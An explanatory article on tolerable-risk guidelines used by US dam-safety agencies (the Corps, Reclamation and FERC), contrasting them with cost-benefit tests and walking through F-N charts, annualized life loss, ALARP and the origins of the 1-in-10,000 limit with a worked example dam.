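# Tolerable-Risk Guidelines in US Dam Safety, Compared with Cost-Benefit Tests, and What They Offer for Limiting Catastrophic AI Risk

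## What is a tolerable-risk guideline, and how does it differ from a cost-benefit test?

A tolerable-risk guideline is a numerical limit on the risk that a hazardous structure or activity may impose on other people. For a dam, the limit may be a yearly chance of failure, a yearly chance of death for someone living downstream, or an expected number of deaths per year. An owner whose dam exceeds the limit must in principle reduce the risk, even if the repair costs more than the monetary value of the lives and property it protects. Under a cost-benefit test, an agency adds up an action's expected benefits and costs, and goes ahead if the benefits are larger. Anyone who wants to cap the risk of an AI catastrophe has to choose between these two approaches or combine them, and US dam agencies have about three decades of practice with tolerable-risk guidelines.

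### The agencies and the Teton failure

Two federal agencies run many of the country's largest dams. The US Army Corps of Engineers (the Corps) operates more than 700 dams, mainly for flood control, navigation and hydropower. The Bureau of Reclamation (Reclamation), part of the Department of the Interior, stores water for farms and cities in the West. Its *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) cover 360 storage dams and dikes rated "high" or "significant" hazard. The rating describes the harm a failure would do, not how likely a failure is. The failure of a high-hazard dam would probably kill people downstream, while the failure of a significant-hazard dam would mainly threaten property, services or the environment.

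On June 5, 1976, Reclamation's new Teton Dam in Idaho failed while its reservoir was filling for the first time. Water had seeped through fractured rock at one end of the dam and was washing out the embankment's fine soil from within. Workers saw muddy leaks that morning, and the dam breached before noon. The flood killed 11 people and wrecked several towns. No storm or earthquake had struck, and Reclamation was one of the world's most experienced dam builders.

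President Carter ordered a review of federal dam safety in 1977, and in 1978 Congress passed the Reclamation Safety of Dams Act, which authorized the Interior Department to modify existing Reclamation dams for safety. Carrying out that Act is still the primary purpose of Reclamation's dam safety program. The program's mission is to keep Reclamation's dams from presenting "unreasonable risk" to people, property and the environment. That phrase doesn't specify how much risk is unreasonable, so Reclamation uses its guideline values as a working definition.

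### From design standards to estimated risk

For most of the twentieth century, engineers judged dams against design standards. They estimated an extreme flood, often the "probable maximum flood" (the largest that the weather and terrain of a river basin could plausibly produce), and the strongest earthquake that nearby faults could plausibly cause, then checked whether the dam would withstand both. This method is clear and doesn't require estimating very small probabilities.

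The standard is less useful when an owner has hundreds of aging dams and a limited budget. A dam that could almost withstand the extreme flood and a dam that a far smaller flood would destroy both fail the standard, so the result is a poor guide to which one to repair first. Teton showed that the standard also does not cover some failure modes, which are specific chains of events by which a dam could release its reservoir uncontrolled. Internal erosion, for example, can start at an ordinary water level, with no extreme event to design for.

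Both agencies responded by estimating how likely each failure mode is and how many people it would kill. Reclamation was doing this by the early 1990s, and the Corps followed later. The Corps' *Safety of Dams* (2014), its governing regulation at the time, describes a move from a "solely standards-based approach" to managing the risk of all its dams as one portfolio. The Corps kept the standards, and its engineers still check each dam against a list of essential engineering guidelines.

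Some people in the field had suspected that risk assessment was a way to justify cheaper repairs. The Corps answers with a passage from the Australian National Committee on Large Dams, whose guidelines it adapted. The committee argues that an assessment may show that a cheaper repair is enough, but could as easily show that a dam needs a stricter and more expensive one. Reclamation reports that the approach has led to better-supported decisions and to spending in line with the threat each dam poses. Reclamation is judging its own program, however, and concedes that other methods might achieve the same.

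### What the agencies measure

*Individual risk* is the yearly chance that the hazard kills the person most exposed to it. Suppose a dam has a one in 20,000 chance of failing in a given year. The most exposed resident is at home in the flood's path half the time, and if a flood hit while she was there, she would have a one in two chance of drowning. Her individual risk is one in 80,000 a year, which is lower than the dam's annual failure probability because she may be away or may escape.

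*Societal risk* is the chance of accidents that kill many people at once. If a town grows up around that resident's house, her own risk stays the same, but a failure that would have killed one person might now kill 200. With the same one-in-20,000 chance of failure, expected deaths rise from 0.00005 to 0.01 a year. Reclamation calls this figure annualized life loss, and the Corps calls it average annual life loss. The Corps and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates non-federal hydropower dams, set societal limits alongside individual ones because they hold that society is more averse to a single disaster with many deaths than to a larger number of deaths spread over many small accidents. FERC's *Risk-Informed Decision Making Guidelines* (2016) cite the British safety regulator for this empirical claim about public attitudes.

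*Incremental risk* is the additional risk from the dam failing. In a great flood, even a sound dam may release so much water through its spillway that people downstream drown. If such a flood would kill 5 people with the dam intact and 45 if it breached, the incremental loss is 40. The US Army Corps of Engineers compares only this increment with its limits. It estimates and publishes the "non-breach" risk separately, so a dam can meet every guideline even if people living downstream still face serious danger from floods.

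The *value of a statistical life* is the dollar amount an agency assigns to preventing one expected death, derived from what people pay for small reductions in risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to cut their chance of dying this year by one in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, and that total is the value of a statistical life. It reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks spread over many people, not the worth of a particular person. The Corps uses the Department of Transportation's figure.

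### Three regions of risk

Dam safety took the idea of tolerable risk from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's regulator of workplace and industrial hazards. FERC presents the regulator's 2001 framework as a triangle standing on its point. Risk rises toward the wide top, and the width suggests how much effort the risk requires.

- In the *unacceptable* region at the top, the regulator rules out the activity whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity going.
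- In the *tolerable* region in the middle, people put up with the risk for the sake of the benefits, on conditions.
- In the *broadly acceptable* region at the bottom, the risk is comparable to those that people treat as trivial in daily life, and it usually calls for no further reduction.

The tolerable risk limit separates the top region from the middle one. Both the Corps and Reclamation set their basic threshold for annual failure probability at one in 10,000.

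A risk must fall below that line to count as tolerable, but that is not enough. The Corps and FERC both use a definition with four conditions, adapted from the British text. Society must be willing to live with the risk to secure certain benefits, must not regard it as negligible or as something it might ignore, and must be confident that the owner is managing it properly. The owner must also keep the risk under review and reduce it further "if and as practicable". Two of the four conditions concern the owner's conduct, so a dam with a low estimated risk and a negligent owner would not meet the definition. The last condition expresses the principle of ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", which governs how far below the limit an owner should reduce the risk.

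The definition depends on what society will tolerate, which is hard to find out. FERC says researchers can infer tolerance from the risks people have lived with in the past, or ask people directly with questionnaires. Inference from the past works poorly for dams, because few recent US failures have killed anyone and attitudes change over the decades. FERC also quotes the decision scientist Baruch Fischhoff, who objects that people never chose many of those past risks, so basing a standard on them means "enshrining the injustices of the past". FERC concludes that the question lies outside dam engineering and needs social scientists, but in the meantime it decides on society's behalf.

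The Bureau of Reclamation avoids the difficulty by applying its guidelines only to its own dams and taking no position on what risk society is or should be willing to accept. It therefore speaks of guideline values, above which the case for action grows stronger, and doesn't use the term "tolerable" as other agencies do. Its thresholds are largely the same as theirs.

The US Army Corps of Engineers does not apply the "broadly acceptable" category at the bottom of the British triangle to its dams, because it considers the category inappropriate given the nature of the hazard. In Britain, a chemical plant can in theory become so safe that the regulator stops asking for further reductions in risk. The Corps, by contrast, must keep a dam under review and consider whether further reduction is practicable, however low the estimated risk, though the case for spending weakens as the risk falls.

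### The net-benefit test

The federal government's standard statement of the cost-benefit rule is Circular A-4, guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews major regulations. The underlying duty comes from Executive Order 12866 of 1993, which allows an agency to adopt a regulation only after a reasoned determination that the benefits "justify its costs" (quoted in OMB's *Circular A-4*, 2023). When analysts can express all the effects in money, they subtract each option's costs from its benefits to get its net benefits. The order directs agencies to choose the approach that maximizes net benefits, unless a statute requires something else.

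In February 2025 OMB revoked the 2023 text and reinstated the version of September 2003, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The White House's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) had directed it to do so in January. The basic test is the same in both versions, but the reinstated one differs in ways that matter for rare disasters. Its standard discount rates are 3 and 7 percent a year, against 2 percent in the 2023 revision, so deaths prevented decades from now count for less. It also defines the most efficient option as the one with the largest net benefits, regardless of who receives them, whereas the 2023 revision allowed agencies to give extra weight to gains for poorer people.

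Circular A-4 covers regulations, not repairs to federal dams, but its reasoning is easy to apply to them. Suppose a safety measure costs $3 million a year and prevents one expected death every four years. At $10 million per statistical life, the prevented deaths are worth $2.5 million a year, so the measure fails the test unless it also averts at least $500,000 a year in property damage and other losses. The result is the same whether the risk falls on one family or is spread over a state. The test also sets no limit on risk, so an activity with large enough benefits can justify any level of risk to the people nearby.

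### Equity and efficiency

The Corps and FERC trace the contrast to two principles, equity and efficiency, which they take from the International Commission on Large Dams. Equity is the right of individuals and society to protection, with the goal of placing everyone on an essentially equal footing in the risks they face. It supports a limit on risk that applies whatever the cost. Efficiency is the need to use society's resources where they achieve the greatest benefit, which supports spending on safety until another dollar buys only a dollar's worth of benefit.

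A risk limit achieves equity only in part. A family just under the limit still faces far more danger from dams than a family living on a hill. The limit sets a minimum level of protection, on the principle that nobody should bear more than a set risk for the benefit of others. However, the US Army Corps of Engineers allows government to tolerate a higher risk in "extraordinary circumstances", where a dam brings special benefits to society at large.

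Cost still matters under a tolerable-risk limit. The Corps rejects trading public safety against a project's other benefits, but it looks for the most cost-effective way to reach the limit and considers cost-effectiveness when deciding how far below it to go. It also cites OMB's principle of choosing the option with the greatest net improvement in social welfare, which is broad enough to include equity. The Corps acknowledges that equity and efficiency can conflict and that those writing the guidelines must balance them. Efficiency can therefore influence where an agency sets the limit, but cost does not justify exceeding it.

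All three agencies call their decisions "risk-informed", and the Corps and FERC expressly reject "risk-based". The Corps objects that "risk-based" can imply that life-safety decisions reduce to simple numerical answers. In a risk-informed decision, the risk estimate is one input alongside conventional engineering analysis and experienced judgment. FERC wants reviewers to consider how much confidence the estimate deserves and whether the repair could do harm, because fixing one failure mode can make another more likely.

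At the Bureau of Reclamation, engineers write a "dam safety case", an argument that reconciles the risk estimate with the dam's design, construction and current condition. A well-founded case can justify taking no further action for now on a dam whose estimated risk is above the guideline, or doing work on a dam whose estimated risk is already below it. Reclamation allows this because it considers both the estimates and the guideline values inexact. The drawback is that an outsider who knows only a dam's estimated risk and the guideline value cannot tell what the agency will decide.

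## What limits do the Corps and Reclamation set?

The US Army Corps of Engineers tests each of its dams against four numerical limits, and a dam has to meet all of them. The limits apply only to incremental risk.

| What the Corps measures | Limit |
|---|---|
| Annual failure probability, all failure modes together | Below 1 in 10,000 |
| Individual risk, for the person most exposed | Below 1 in 10,000 a year |
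| Yearly chance of an accident that kills N or more people | Below 0.001 divided by N, for every N |
| Annualized life loss | Below 0.001 deaths a year |

The Corps calls a risk at or above a limit "unacceptable except in extraordinary circumstances". It should bring the risk down to the limit "regardless of cost considerations", and keep reducing it until it is as low as reasonably practicable. There are no numerical limits for economic or environmental harm. If a dam's failure would kill few people or none, engineers judge the dam mainly by its failure probability and the economic losses.

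The same four limits apply to new dams and major modifications, although the Corps expects modern design to put a new dam further below them. The Australian committee, by contrast, sets a stricter individual limit for new dams (1 in 100,000) than for existing ones (1 in 10,000), according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Governance and Guidelines* (2019), a chapter of a manual that the two US agencies share.

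The Corps' numbers date from 2014 and appear to be current. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Reformed Unified Facilities Criteria (UFC) and Modernized Whole Building Design Guide (WBDG)* (2026) lists a design bulletin, revised in August 2025, that the Corps plans to incorporate into the regulation that contains these numbers.

### Failure probability and individual risk

Analysts test a dam against the first limit using only the combined probability of all its failure modes, whether caused by floods, earthquakes or ordinary operation. The US Army Corps of Engineers also wants each failure mode's contribution recorded, because it shows engineers where a repair or a better warning system would help most.

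The limits on failure probability and individual risk are the same number, and individual risk is never higher than the failure probability, so a dam that meets the limit on failure probability also meets the limit on individual risk.

Reclamation has no separate test for individual risk. It explains in the shared manual that it makes the cautious simplifying assumption that the most exposed person is always in danger, and it uses the probability of dam failure as its measure of individual risk.

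### An example dam

A hypothetical dam with three failure modes helps illustrate the two societal limits. Internal erosion is the most likely, but it develops slowly enough for most people to escape. A strong earthquake would breach the dam with little warning. An extreme flood could overtop the dam and wash it out, which would kill 300 more people than the flood alone.

| Failure mode | Yearly probability | Deaths | Expected deaths per year |
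|---|---|---|---|
| Internal erosion | 0.00006 | 5 | 0.0003 |
| Earthquake | 0.00002 | 40 | 0.0008 |
| Overtopping | 0.000003 | 300 | 0.0009 |
| Whole dam | 0.000083 | | 0.0020 |

The annual failure probability is 0.000083, or about 1 in 12,000, so the dam passes the first test. It also passes the individual test, because even a person certain to drown in any of the three floods would have that same yearly risk of death. Adding the probabilities slightly overcounts, because two failure modes could occur in the same year. The error rarely matters at probabilities this small, though the Bureau of Reclamation tells its analysts to use the exact formula in some cases.

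### Reading an F-N chart

An F-N chart plots the yearly chance F of an accident that kills N or more people against N. Both axes are logarithmic, with each step multiplying the value by ten, so one chart can show both frequent small accidents and very rare large ones.

The curve is easiest to build from the right, starting with the worst accident. For the example dam, only overtopping could kill more than 40 people, so F is 0.000003 for every N from 41 to 300. At 40 deaths, the earthquake failure also counts, and F rises to 0.000023. At five deaths or fewer, all three failure modes count, and F is 0.000083. The curve therefore descends in steps from left to right.

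The Corps' limit is a straight line on the same chart. It runs from 1 in 1,000 at one death to 1 in a million at 1,000 deaths, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times less likely. Each stair is flat while the limit falls, so a stair comes closest to the limit at its right-hand end, and it is enough to compare the two at those three points.

| Deaths (N) | Yearly chance of N or more deaths (F) | Limit (0.001 divided by N) |
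|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.000083 | 0.0002 |
| 40 | 0.000023 | 0.000025 |
| 300 | 0.000003 | 0.0000033 |

The dam passes at all three points, with plenty of room at 5 deaths and very little at 40 and 300.

The chart shows the chance of N *or more* deaths, but the US Army Corps of Engineers notes that statistics textbooks usually plot the chance of *more than* N deaths. Under the textbook convention, the value at 40 deaths would be 0.000003 instead of 0.000023, and the dam would look far safer at that point than it is.

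A real F-N curve has many more steps than this one, because analysts sort every combination of load, failure mode and circumstances by its death toll. Suppose the overtopping failure would kill 500 people at night and 100 by day, and is equally likely at either time. Its average death toll would still be 300, but the F-N chart would show the spread, with the curve now extending to 500 deaths at a probability of 0.0000015.

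### Reading an f-N chart

The other chart plots each failure mode as a single point. The point's height, marked with a small f, is the yearly probability of that failure alone, without adding the probabilities of worse accidents. Its horizontal position is the number of deaths the failure would cause. The example dam has points at 5 deaths and a probability of 0.00006, at 40 deaths and 0.00002, and at 300 deaths and 0.000003.

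Multiplying a point's two coordinates gives its expected deaths per year. Points with the same product lie on a downward-sloping diagonal, and the Corps draws its life-loss limit along the diagonal where the product is 0.001. All three failure modes are below this limit. Overtopping has the highest expected loss, at 0.0009 deaths per year.

The limit applies to the whole dam, however, which is plotted as its own point. The point's height is the dam's total failure probability, 0.000083. Its horizontal position is the average number of deaths per failure, which the Corps calculates by dividing annualized life loss by failure probability. Here that is 0.002 divided by 0.000083, or about 24. The limit at 24 deaths is about 0.000041. The dam's failure probability is twice that, so it fails the fourth test.

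No failure of this dam would kill the average of 24 people. The Bureau of Reclamation considers this average uninformative because a dam "cannot fail in an 'average' manner". It positions its total marker by failure probability and annualized life loss, using the diagonal contours printed on the chart. It ignores the horizontal reading, but the marker ends up in the same place.

### Why the dam passes one test and fails the other

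The F-N test compares one death toll at a time with the limit. The example dam is at 92 percent of the limit for 40 deaths and 90 percent for 300 deaths, but the test does not add these percentages together. Annualized life loss does add the risks from each cause of failure. Internal erosion contributes 0.0003 deaths a year, the earthquake 0.0008 and overtopping 0.0009, for a total of 0.002.

Annualized life loss is the sum of F over every N from 1 upward, because an accident that kills 40 people counts once at each value of N from 1 to 40. For this dam the sum is 5 × 0.000083, plus 35 × 0.000023, plus 260 × 0.000003, which again comes to 0.002. The life-loss limit therefore caps the area under the F-N curve, plotted on linear scales, while the F-N limit caps the curve's height at each point. A dam with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 and a curve just under the F-N limit up to 300 deaths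 would have an annualized life loss of about 0.0044, more than four times what the Corps allows.

A dam that breaks the F-N limit always breaks the annualized life-loss limit too. Suppose a dam breaks the F-N limit at 100 deaths, meaning its yearly chance of killing 100 or more people is above 1 in 100,000. Those accidents alone contribute more than 100 × 0.00001, or 0.001, deaths a year, which breaks the life-loss limit. The same arithmetic holds at any death toll. A dam that meets the limits on failure probability and annualized life loss will therefore also meet the Corps' other two limits, on individual risk and the F-N curve.

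This supports Reclamation's decision not to use F-N charts. Reclamation says it does not see them as conveying unique information. The F-N limit adds nothing to the life-loss limit as a pass-or-fail test, but the chart does distinguish a dam that might kill a few people fairly often from one that might kill hundreds very rarely. The shared manual recommends the chart where the possible death tolls vary widely.

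The limits also affect which repair looks most useful. Internal erosion accounts for 72 percent of the example dam's failure probability but only 15 percent of its annualized life loss, so fixing it alone would still leave an annualized life loss of 0.0017. Repairing only the other two failure modes would bring the total below 0.001 if it cut the probability of each by about 60 percent. A warning system that more than halved the deaths from each failure mode would also be enough, without making the dam any less likely to fail.

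### Extraordinary circumstances

The US Army Corps of Engineers allows an exception to all of its limits for dams with special benefits to society. It expects to use the exception where a failure would kill many people and do great economic damage but is very unlikely, and where up-to-date safety measures are already in place. A dam with a 1 in 500,000 yearly chance of failing and killing 2,000 people would fit this description. Its failure probability is 50 times lower than the limit, but its annualized life loss is 0.004, which is four times the limit.

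Headquarters decides each case on its merits. It scrutinizes the analysis behind the risk estimate and how much confidence the estimate deserves, and it expects full compliance with the Corps' essential engineering guidelines. The regulation doesn't specify how large the benefits must be or how far above the limit a dam may stay. The exception therefore lets the agency that owns the dam decide whether to count the dam's benefits, which the limit alone excludes.

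FERC has adopted nearly the same wording for the dams it regulates, but adds that such cases often arise because the owner has no adequate and feasible way to reduce the risk further. This is a different justification, based on what the owner can do rather than what society gains.

The 2014 dam regulation bases its exception on the dam's benefits, but for levees the Corps also accepts cost as a reason to exceed the limit. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Incorporating Life Safety in to Planning Studies* (2019) applies the same 1 in 10,000 individual limit and a societal limit to levees. If there is no cost-effective or acceptable way to reduce a levee's risk further, the Corps may treat that as an exceptional circumstance and consider the risk tolerable even though it exceeds the limit.

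The levee guidance sets out four guidelines, which correspond to the four conditions in the definition of tolerable risk. The first contains the numerical limits. The second turns the condition that society must not ignore the risk into a duty to tell the community about it. In its *Interim Approach for Risk-Informed Designs for Dam and Levee Projects* (2022), the US Army Corps of Engineers adopted a set of four guidelines for both dams and levees as its "decision goal for life safety".

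### Failures that could kill 1,000 people or more

The US Army Corps of Engineers requires an official review of benefits and risks, of the kind it uses for extraordinary circumstances, if a dam failure could kill 1,000 people or more and its probability is below 1 in a million a year. The F-N limit falls to 1 in a million a year at 1,000 deaths, so meeting the limit is not enough for a dam that could kill more people than that, because it will always need this review as well.

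The regulation is slightly inconsistent about when the review applies. It requires both conditions for annualized life loss, but the passage on the F-N limit joins them with "or," so a potential loss of 1,000 lives would seem to be enough at any probability. FERC requires both conditions in both places.

Reclamation had a similar region on its earlier chart. Reclamation's *Interim Dam Safety Public Protection Guidelines* (2011) explains that estimates below 1 in a million a year are hard to defend, and that a dam capable of killing more than 1,000 people needs a stronger demonstration that its benefits are worth the hazard. It lists questions engineers should ask in these cases, such as whether the dam has robust and redundant defenses or relies on a single feature, and whether Reclamation can responsibly operate it given the risk as engineers understand it.

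The agencies considered simpler rules for this region. One was a vertical line on the chart, beyond which a potential death toll would be unacceptable however unlikely the failure. The Bureau of Reclamation says in the shared manual that this could force the closure of dams with extremely valuable benefits. The agencies also chose not to set a probability below which nobody needs to consider reducing the risk. They preferred to weigh all the relevant information in each case rather than rely on uncertain calculations to avoid a difficult decision.

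### Reclamation's three-part guideline

Reclamation now compares its dams with a single line made of three segments, which it set out in 2022.

- *Up to 10 deaths*, the line is flat at a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 a year. It gives everyone downstream the same basic protection, however few people live there.
- *From 10 to 1,000 deaths*, the line falls along an annualized life loss of 0.001. At 100 deaths, for example, the guideline is 1 in 100,000.
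- *Beyond 1,000 deaths*, the line is flat again at 1 in a million.

A failure that would kill 10 people and has an annual probability of 1 in 10,000 has an expected loss of 0.001 deaths a year. A failure that would kill 1,000 people and has an annual probability of 1 in a million has the same expected loss.

For the largest disasters, the last, flat segment is looser than a constant life-loss limit would be. A dam that could kill 10,000 people, with a failure probability just under 1 in a million, has an annualized life loss of almost 0.01. That is nearly ten times the value in the middle of the chart, yet the dam is below the guideline. Reclamation includes the flat segment because, without it, dams that are already very unlikely to fail would compete for money with dams that are much more likely to fail. It relies on ALARP to compensate for the looser limit and expects its teams to look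 harder for practicable improvements as the potential death toll rises.

The example dam is above the guideline. Its total marker lies on the 0.002 diagonal, in the part of the chart where the guideline is 0.001. Each of the three failure modes plots below the line, so a reader who looked only at their markers would miss that the total is above it.

Reclamation kept the basic values from 2011 but changed how it draws and uses them. The earlier chart had two overlapping lines, one for failure probability and one for annualized life loss, and readers inside and outside the agency had trouble telling which line governed a given part of the chart. The new chart removes that confusion by using a single line. Reclamation also deleted the dashed edge of the region for unlikely but very deadly failures. It used to consider ALARP specifically in that region, and now considers it anywhere on the chart,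 above or below the line.

### What happens when a dam is above the line

The Bureau of Reclamation sees "increasing justification" to reduce or better understand a risk when it is above the agency's guideline, and decreasing justification when it is below. In 2011, the agency stated that the case for action is almost as strong for a dam just below the guideline as for one just above it. According to its *Public Protection Guidelines Rationale*, the agency avoided a title like "tolerable risk criteria" to focus on managing risk rather than tolerating it.

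When a risk estimate is above the guideline but engineers have little confidence in it, they should usually start by collecting data or doing more analysis rather than repairing the dam. They should reduce the risk once they are confident that it is high. Either response could be reasonable for the example dam, because its estimate is twice the guideline and the Bureau of Reclamation considers errors of a factor of two or three in its probability estimates normal enough that they should have little effect on decisions.

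The US Army Corps of Engineers uses stricter language than Reclamation, but the two agencies differ less in practice than their wording suggests. Like Reclamation, the Corps describes the case for action as growing stronger as the risk rises above the limit and weaker as it falls below. If an estimate's range spans a limit, decision-makers should consider whether the part above it is large enough to call for action or more study. In their shared manual, both agencies describe their numbers as guidelines, not strict criteria. However, the Corps, unlike Reclamation, explicitly commits to reaching the limit regardless of cost.

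Engineers aren't free to increase a dam's risk just because it is below the guideline. The Bureau of Reclamation calls it a misuse of risk analysis to remove a standard safety feature just to save money, even if the estimated risk would stay below the guideline. When it modifies a dam to make it safer, its rule of thumb is to aim for a risk one-tenth of the guideline, partly because towns downstream may grow and estimates of floods and earthquakes may rise. Other changes to a dam or its operation should cause no appreciable increase in risk, although decision-makers can accept an increase after weighing the benefits.

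### FERC's second line

FERC's main limits match the Corps'. They are 1 in 10,000 a year for failure probability and individual risk, and 0.001 for the two societal measures. FERC adds a second line a hundred times lower, at 1 in a million a year for individual risk and 0.00001 for annualized life loss. On the F-N chart, the second line means the chance of N or more deaths should be below 0.00001 divided by N.

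FERC considers a risk between the two lines "intolerable unless ALARP conditions are satisfied". If repairs reduced the example dam's annualized life loss to 0.0008, the dam would be under the main limit, but FERC would treat the risk as tolerable only if the owner showed that reducing it further was not reasonably practicable. Below the second line, FERC presumes that the risk is generally tolerable, although the owner should still look for further reductions. The Corps also requires ALARP below its limits, but it has no second line below which it presumes that a risk is tolerable.

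### One reservoir at a time

The Bureau of Reclamation applies its guideline to each reservoir separately, including any smaller dikes that hold back the same water. It does not add up the risks from several reservoirs on a river, or the risks to a town below more than one of them. If a town stands where two dammed rivers meet, each dam can have a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of failing while the town's yearly chance of a dam failure is 1 in 5,000.

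An agency with 300 reservoirs, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given year, should expect a failure about once every 33 years. If each failure would kill 10 people, the most the guideline allows at that probability, the agency should expect an average of 0.3 deaths a year, 300 times the figure for a single dam.

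## Where did the numbers in the limits come from?

The figure of 1 in 10,000 a year came to dam safety from British nuclear regulation. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that the regulator publish guidelines on tolerable risk from nuclear power. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992 after public comment and a second inquiry.

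The regulator started from the risks that British workers already ran. The highest risk that any large group of workers ordinarily accepted was about 1 in 1,000 a year, and only fishermen and small groups such as divers and demolition workers faced more. The regulator made that figure the limit for workers. It judged that the limit for members of the public near a large hazardous plant should be at least ten times lower, which gives 1 in 10,000 a year.

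The Health and Safety Executive offered no calculation for the factor of ten, but observed that the resulting limit, 1 in 10,000, happened to equal the average yearly risk of dying in a traffic accident. Michael Barnes, who led the second inquiry, into a nuclear station at Hinkley Point, proposed 1 in 100,000 instead. The regulator adopted his figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, partly because they could achieve it, but kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum for large plants in any industry. It expected most plants to pose much less risk than that. It estimated that most people living near a nuclear station faced a risk of around 1 in a million.

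The Canadian utility BC Hydro applied this framework to dams in 1993, according to Hartford's *Tolerability of Risk and ALARP* (2021). Hartford, who works there, drew on the advice of John Rimington, the framework's main architect. Rimington had in mind an industrial plant that its operator could keep improving at reasonable cost. He thought the framework suited dams less well because they last for generations and are expensive to strengthen, but he considered it sensible to set a numerical goal for a dam and design to it. Hartford concludes that designers should aim for the very low risk at the bottom of the British triangle, well below the limit.

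### Why Reclamation chose 1 in 10,000

The Bureau of Reclamation issued its first interim guidelines in 1997. *Rationale Used to Develop Reclamation’s Dam Safety Public Protection Guidelines* (2011) gives the fullest explanation of them. It argues mainly that other organizations with similar hazards use 1 in 10,000, that this figure is small next to people's ordinary chance of dying, and that it is lower than the historical failure rate of US dams.

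Britain, Australia, New South Wales and Canada all use 1 in 10,000 for individual risk, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. FERC acknowledges that the dam guidelines rest on the British and Australian work, so the agreement mostly reflects the spread of one number. As late as 2003, the Bureau of Reclamation wrote in its *Guidelines for Achieving Public Protection in Dam Safety Decisionmaking* that the industry had no commonly accepted standard for acceptable risk.

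The Bureau of Reclamation also says that the figure roughly matches thresholds in aviation, nuclear power, and food and drug regulation, but concedes that documentation of those thresholds is extremely hard to find. It traces the first use of the limit for infrastructure to Britain's regulation of oil and gas in the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha platform disaster of July 1988. The British nuclear document had appeared in February 1988, so the figure predates the disaster.

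In 2003 the Bureau of Reclamation also argued that an uncontrolled release would damage public trust in the agency, and that the public might then impose severe and costly constraints on its projects. This helps explain why Reclamation limits the chance of failure and has no separate test for individual risk. Not having that test also spared it what it later called the "potentially complex and unsettling task" of identifying the people most at risk.

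### What the failure records show

Engineers measure failure rates per dam-year, meaning one dam in service for one year. By the time Teton Dam failed in 1976, the Bureau of Reclamation's 365 dams and dikes had accumulated about 10,300 dam-years, and Teton was the only failure. The Bureau compares this record with several wider studies. J. L. Von Thun, a Bureau engineer, and G. A. Hatem, in a Stanford thesis, each compiled US dam failures in 1985. Teams led by Foster and Douglas at the University of New South Wales published estimates in 1998.

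| Record | Failures per 10,000 dam-years |
|---|---|
| Reclamation's dams, to 1976 | About 1 |
| Von Thun, all dams | 1.4 |
| Hatem, all dams | 2.6 |
| Hatem, dams that survived their first five years | 1.1 |
| Foster and Douglas teams, dams that survived their first five years | 0.8 |

Reclamation's own rate is based on one failure in 10,300 dam-years, which gives a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate of about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800 per dam-year. Ending the count in the year of the failure also makes the rate look higher than it would if the count included later years without a failure.

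The national figures are statistically more reliable but cover a different population of dams. Von Thun's total mainly reflects earth dams less than 50 feet high in the eastern United States, and the data include dams that no engineer designed. The rate within each of his categories was typically between 1 and 10 per 10,000.

Hatem's two figures show how much of the danger comes early in a dam's life, as it did at Teton. The relevant rate for an old dam is therefore 1.1 or 0.8, not 2.6. The Bureau of Reclamation takes the drop to 0.8 as a sign that failures are becoming rarer. If 0.8 is right, the average mature dam was already slightly safer than the limit requires.

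None of these rates shows what people accept. Congress passed the 1978 dam safety act in response to failures in the 1960s and 1970s, which suggests that the public found the old rate too high. Reclamation makes the more modest argument that the old rate should be improved on. If every dam must be safer than the old average, the average rate will fall. That is a good reason to set the limit no higher than 1 in 10,000, but it would support 1 in 50,000 just as well.

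Reclamation also considered the limit's effect across all its dams and was "comfortable" with the total risk, although if every dam were at the limit, one would fail every few decades on average.

### Comparison with ordinary mortality

In 2011 the Bureau of Reclamation plotted the yearly chance of death for Americans by age and found that it exceeded 1 in 10,000 at every age. Even the person most exposed to a dam at the 1 in 10,000 limit would therefore be more likely to die from other causes than from the dam failing.

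The Bureau of Reclamation simplified the argument in 2022, hoping to convince readers with no background in decision science. It divided the 2,854,838 deaths among US residents in 2019 by the population of about 328 million, which gives an average yearly risk of death of about 0.009. That is 90 times the limit, so living below a dam that just meets the limit would add only about 1 percent to an average person's risk.

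Most deaths occur in old age, however, so the average doesn't show how much the risk varies with age. The Health and Safety Executive put a British man's yearly chance of dying at 1 in 1,100 at age 20 and 1 in 65 at age 60. An additional yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 would raise the older man's risk by less than 1 percent and the younger man's by 11 percent. For a child, the proportional increase would be even larger.

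The choice of comparison also affects the result. The same 1 in 10,000 risk is about 1 percent of total mortality, but it equals the average risk of a fatal traffic accident in Britain at the time and is 100 times the risk of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home. The British regulator noted that people want the risks others impose on them to be much lower than the risks they choose. Total mortality includes both kinds of risk, along with diseases that nobody imposed.

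The average person's risk is also a poor benchmark for a risk that falls on a few people. A dam may benefit a whole region but endanger only the people in the flood's path. Ten hazards that each added 1 percent to a family's risk would each pass the test, yet together they would add 10 percent. In Reclamation's defense, a dam failure has typically killed only a few percent of the people in the flooded area. If a failure killed 3 percent, the average resident's risk from a dam at the limit would be 3 in a million, though the people closest to the dam would face a much higher risk.

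Even if the comparison is fair, it shows only that the limit is small. Cost helped determine where the Bureau of Reclamation set it. The Bureau argues against a lower limit because each further tenfold reduction would cost taxpayers and water users dramatically more, and at some point the added safety would be inconsequential. It judges 1 in 10,000 to be a reasonable balance but gives no calculation.

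### The line for disasters that kill many people

The societal limit has a separate history, which also begins with nuclear power. In the 1960s the UK Atomic Energy Authority developed the "Farmer curve", a limit on how often a reactor could release radioactive iodine. The larger the release, the rarer it had to be. The Bureau of Reclamation bases its account of later developments on a 1998 review by Ball and Floyd, which covers Britain, Hong Kong and the Netherlands.

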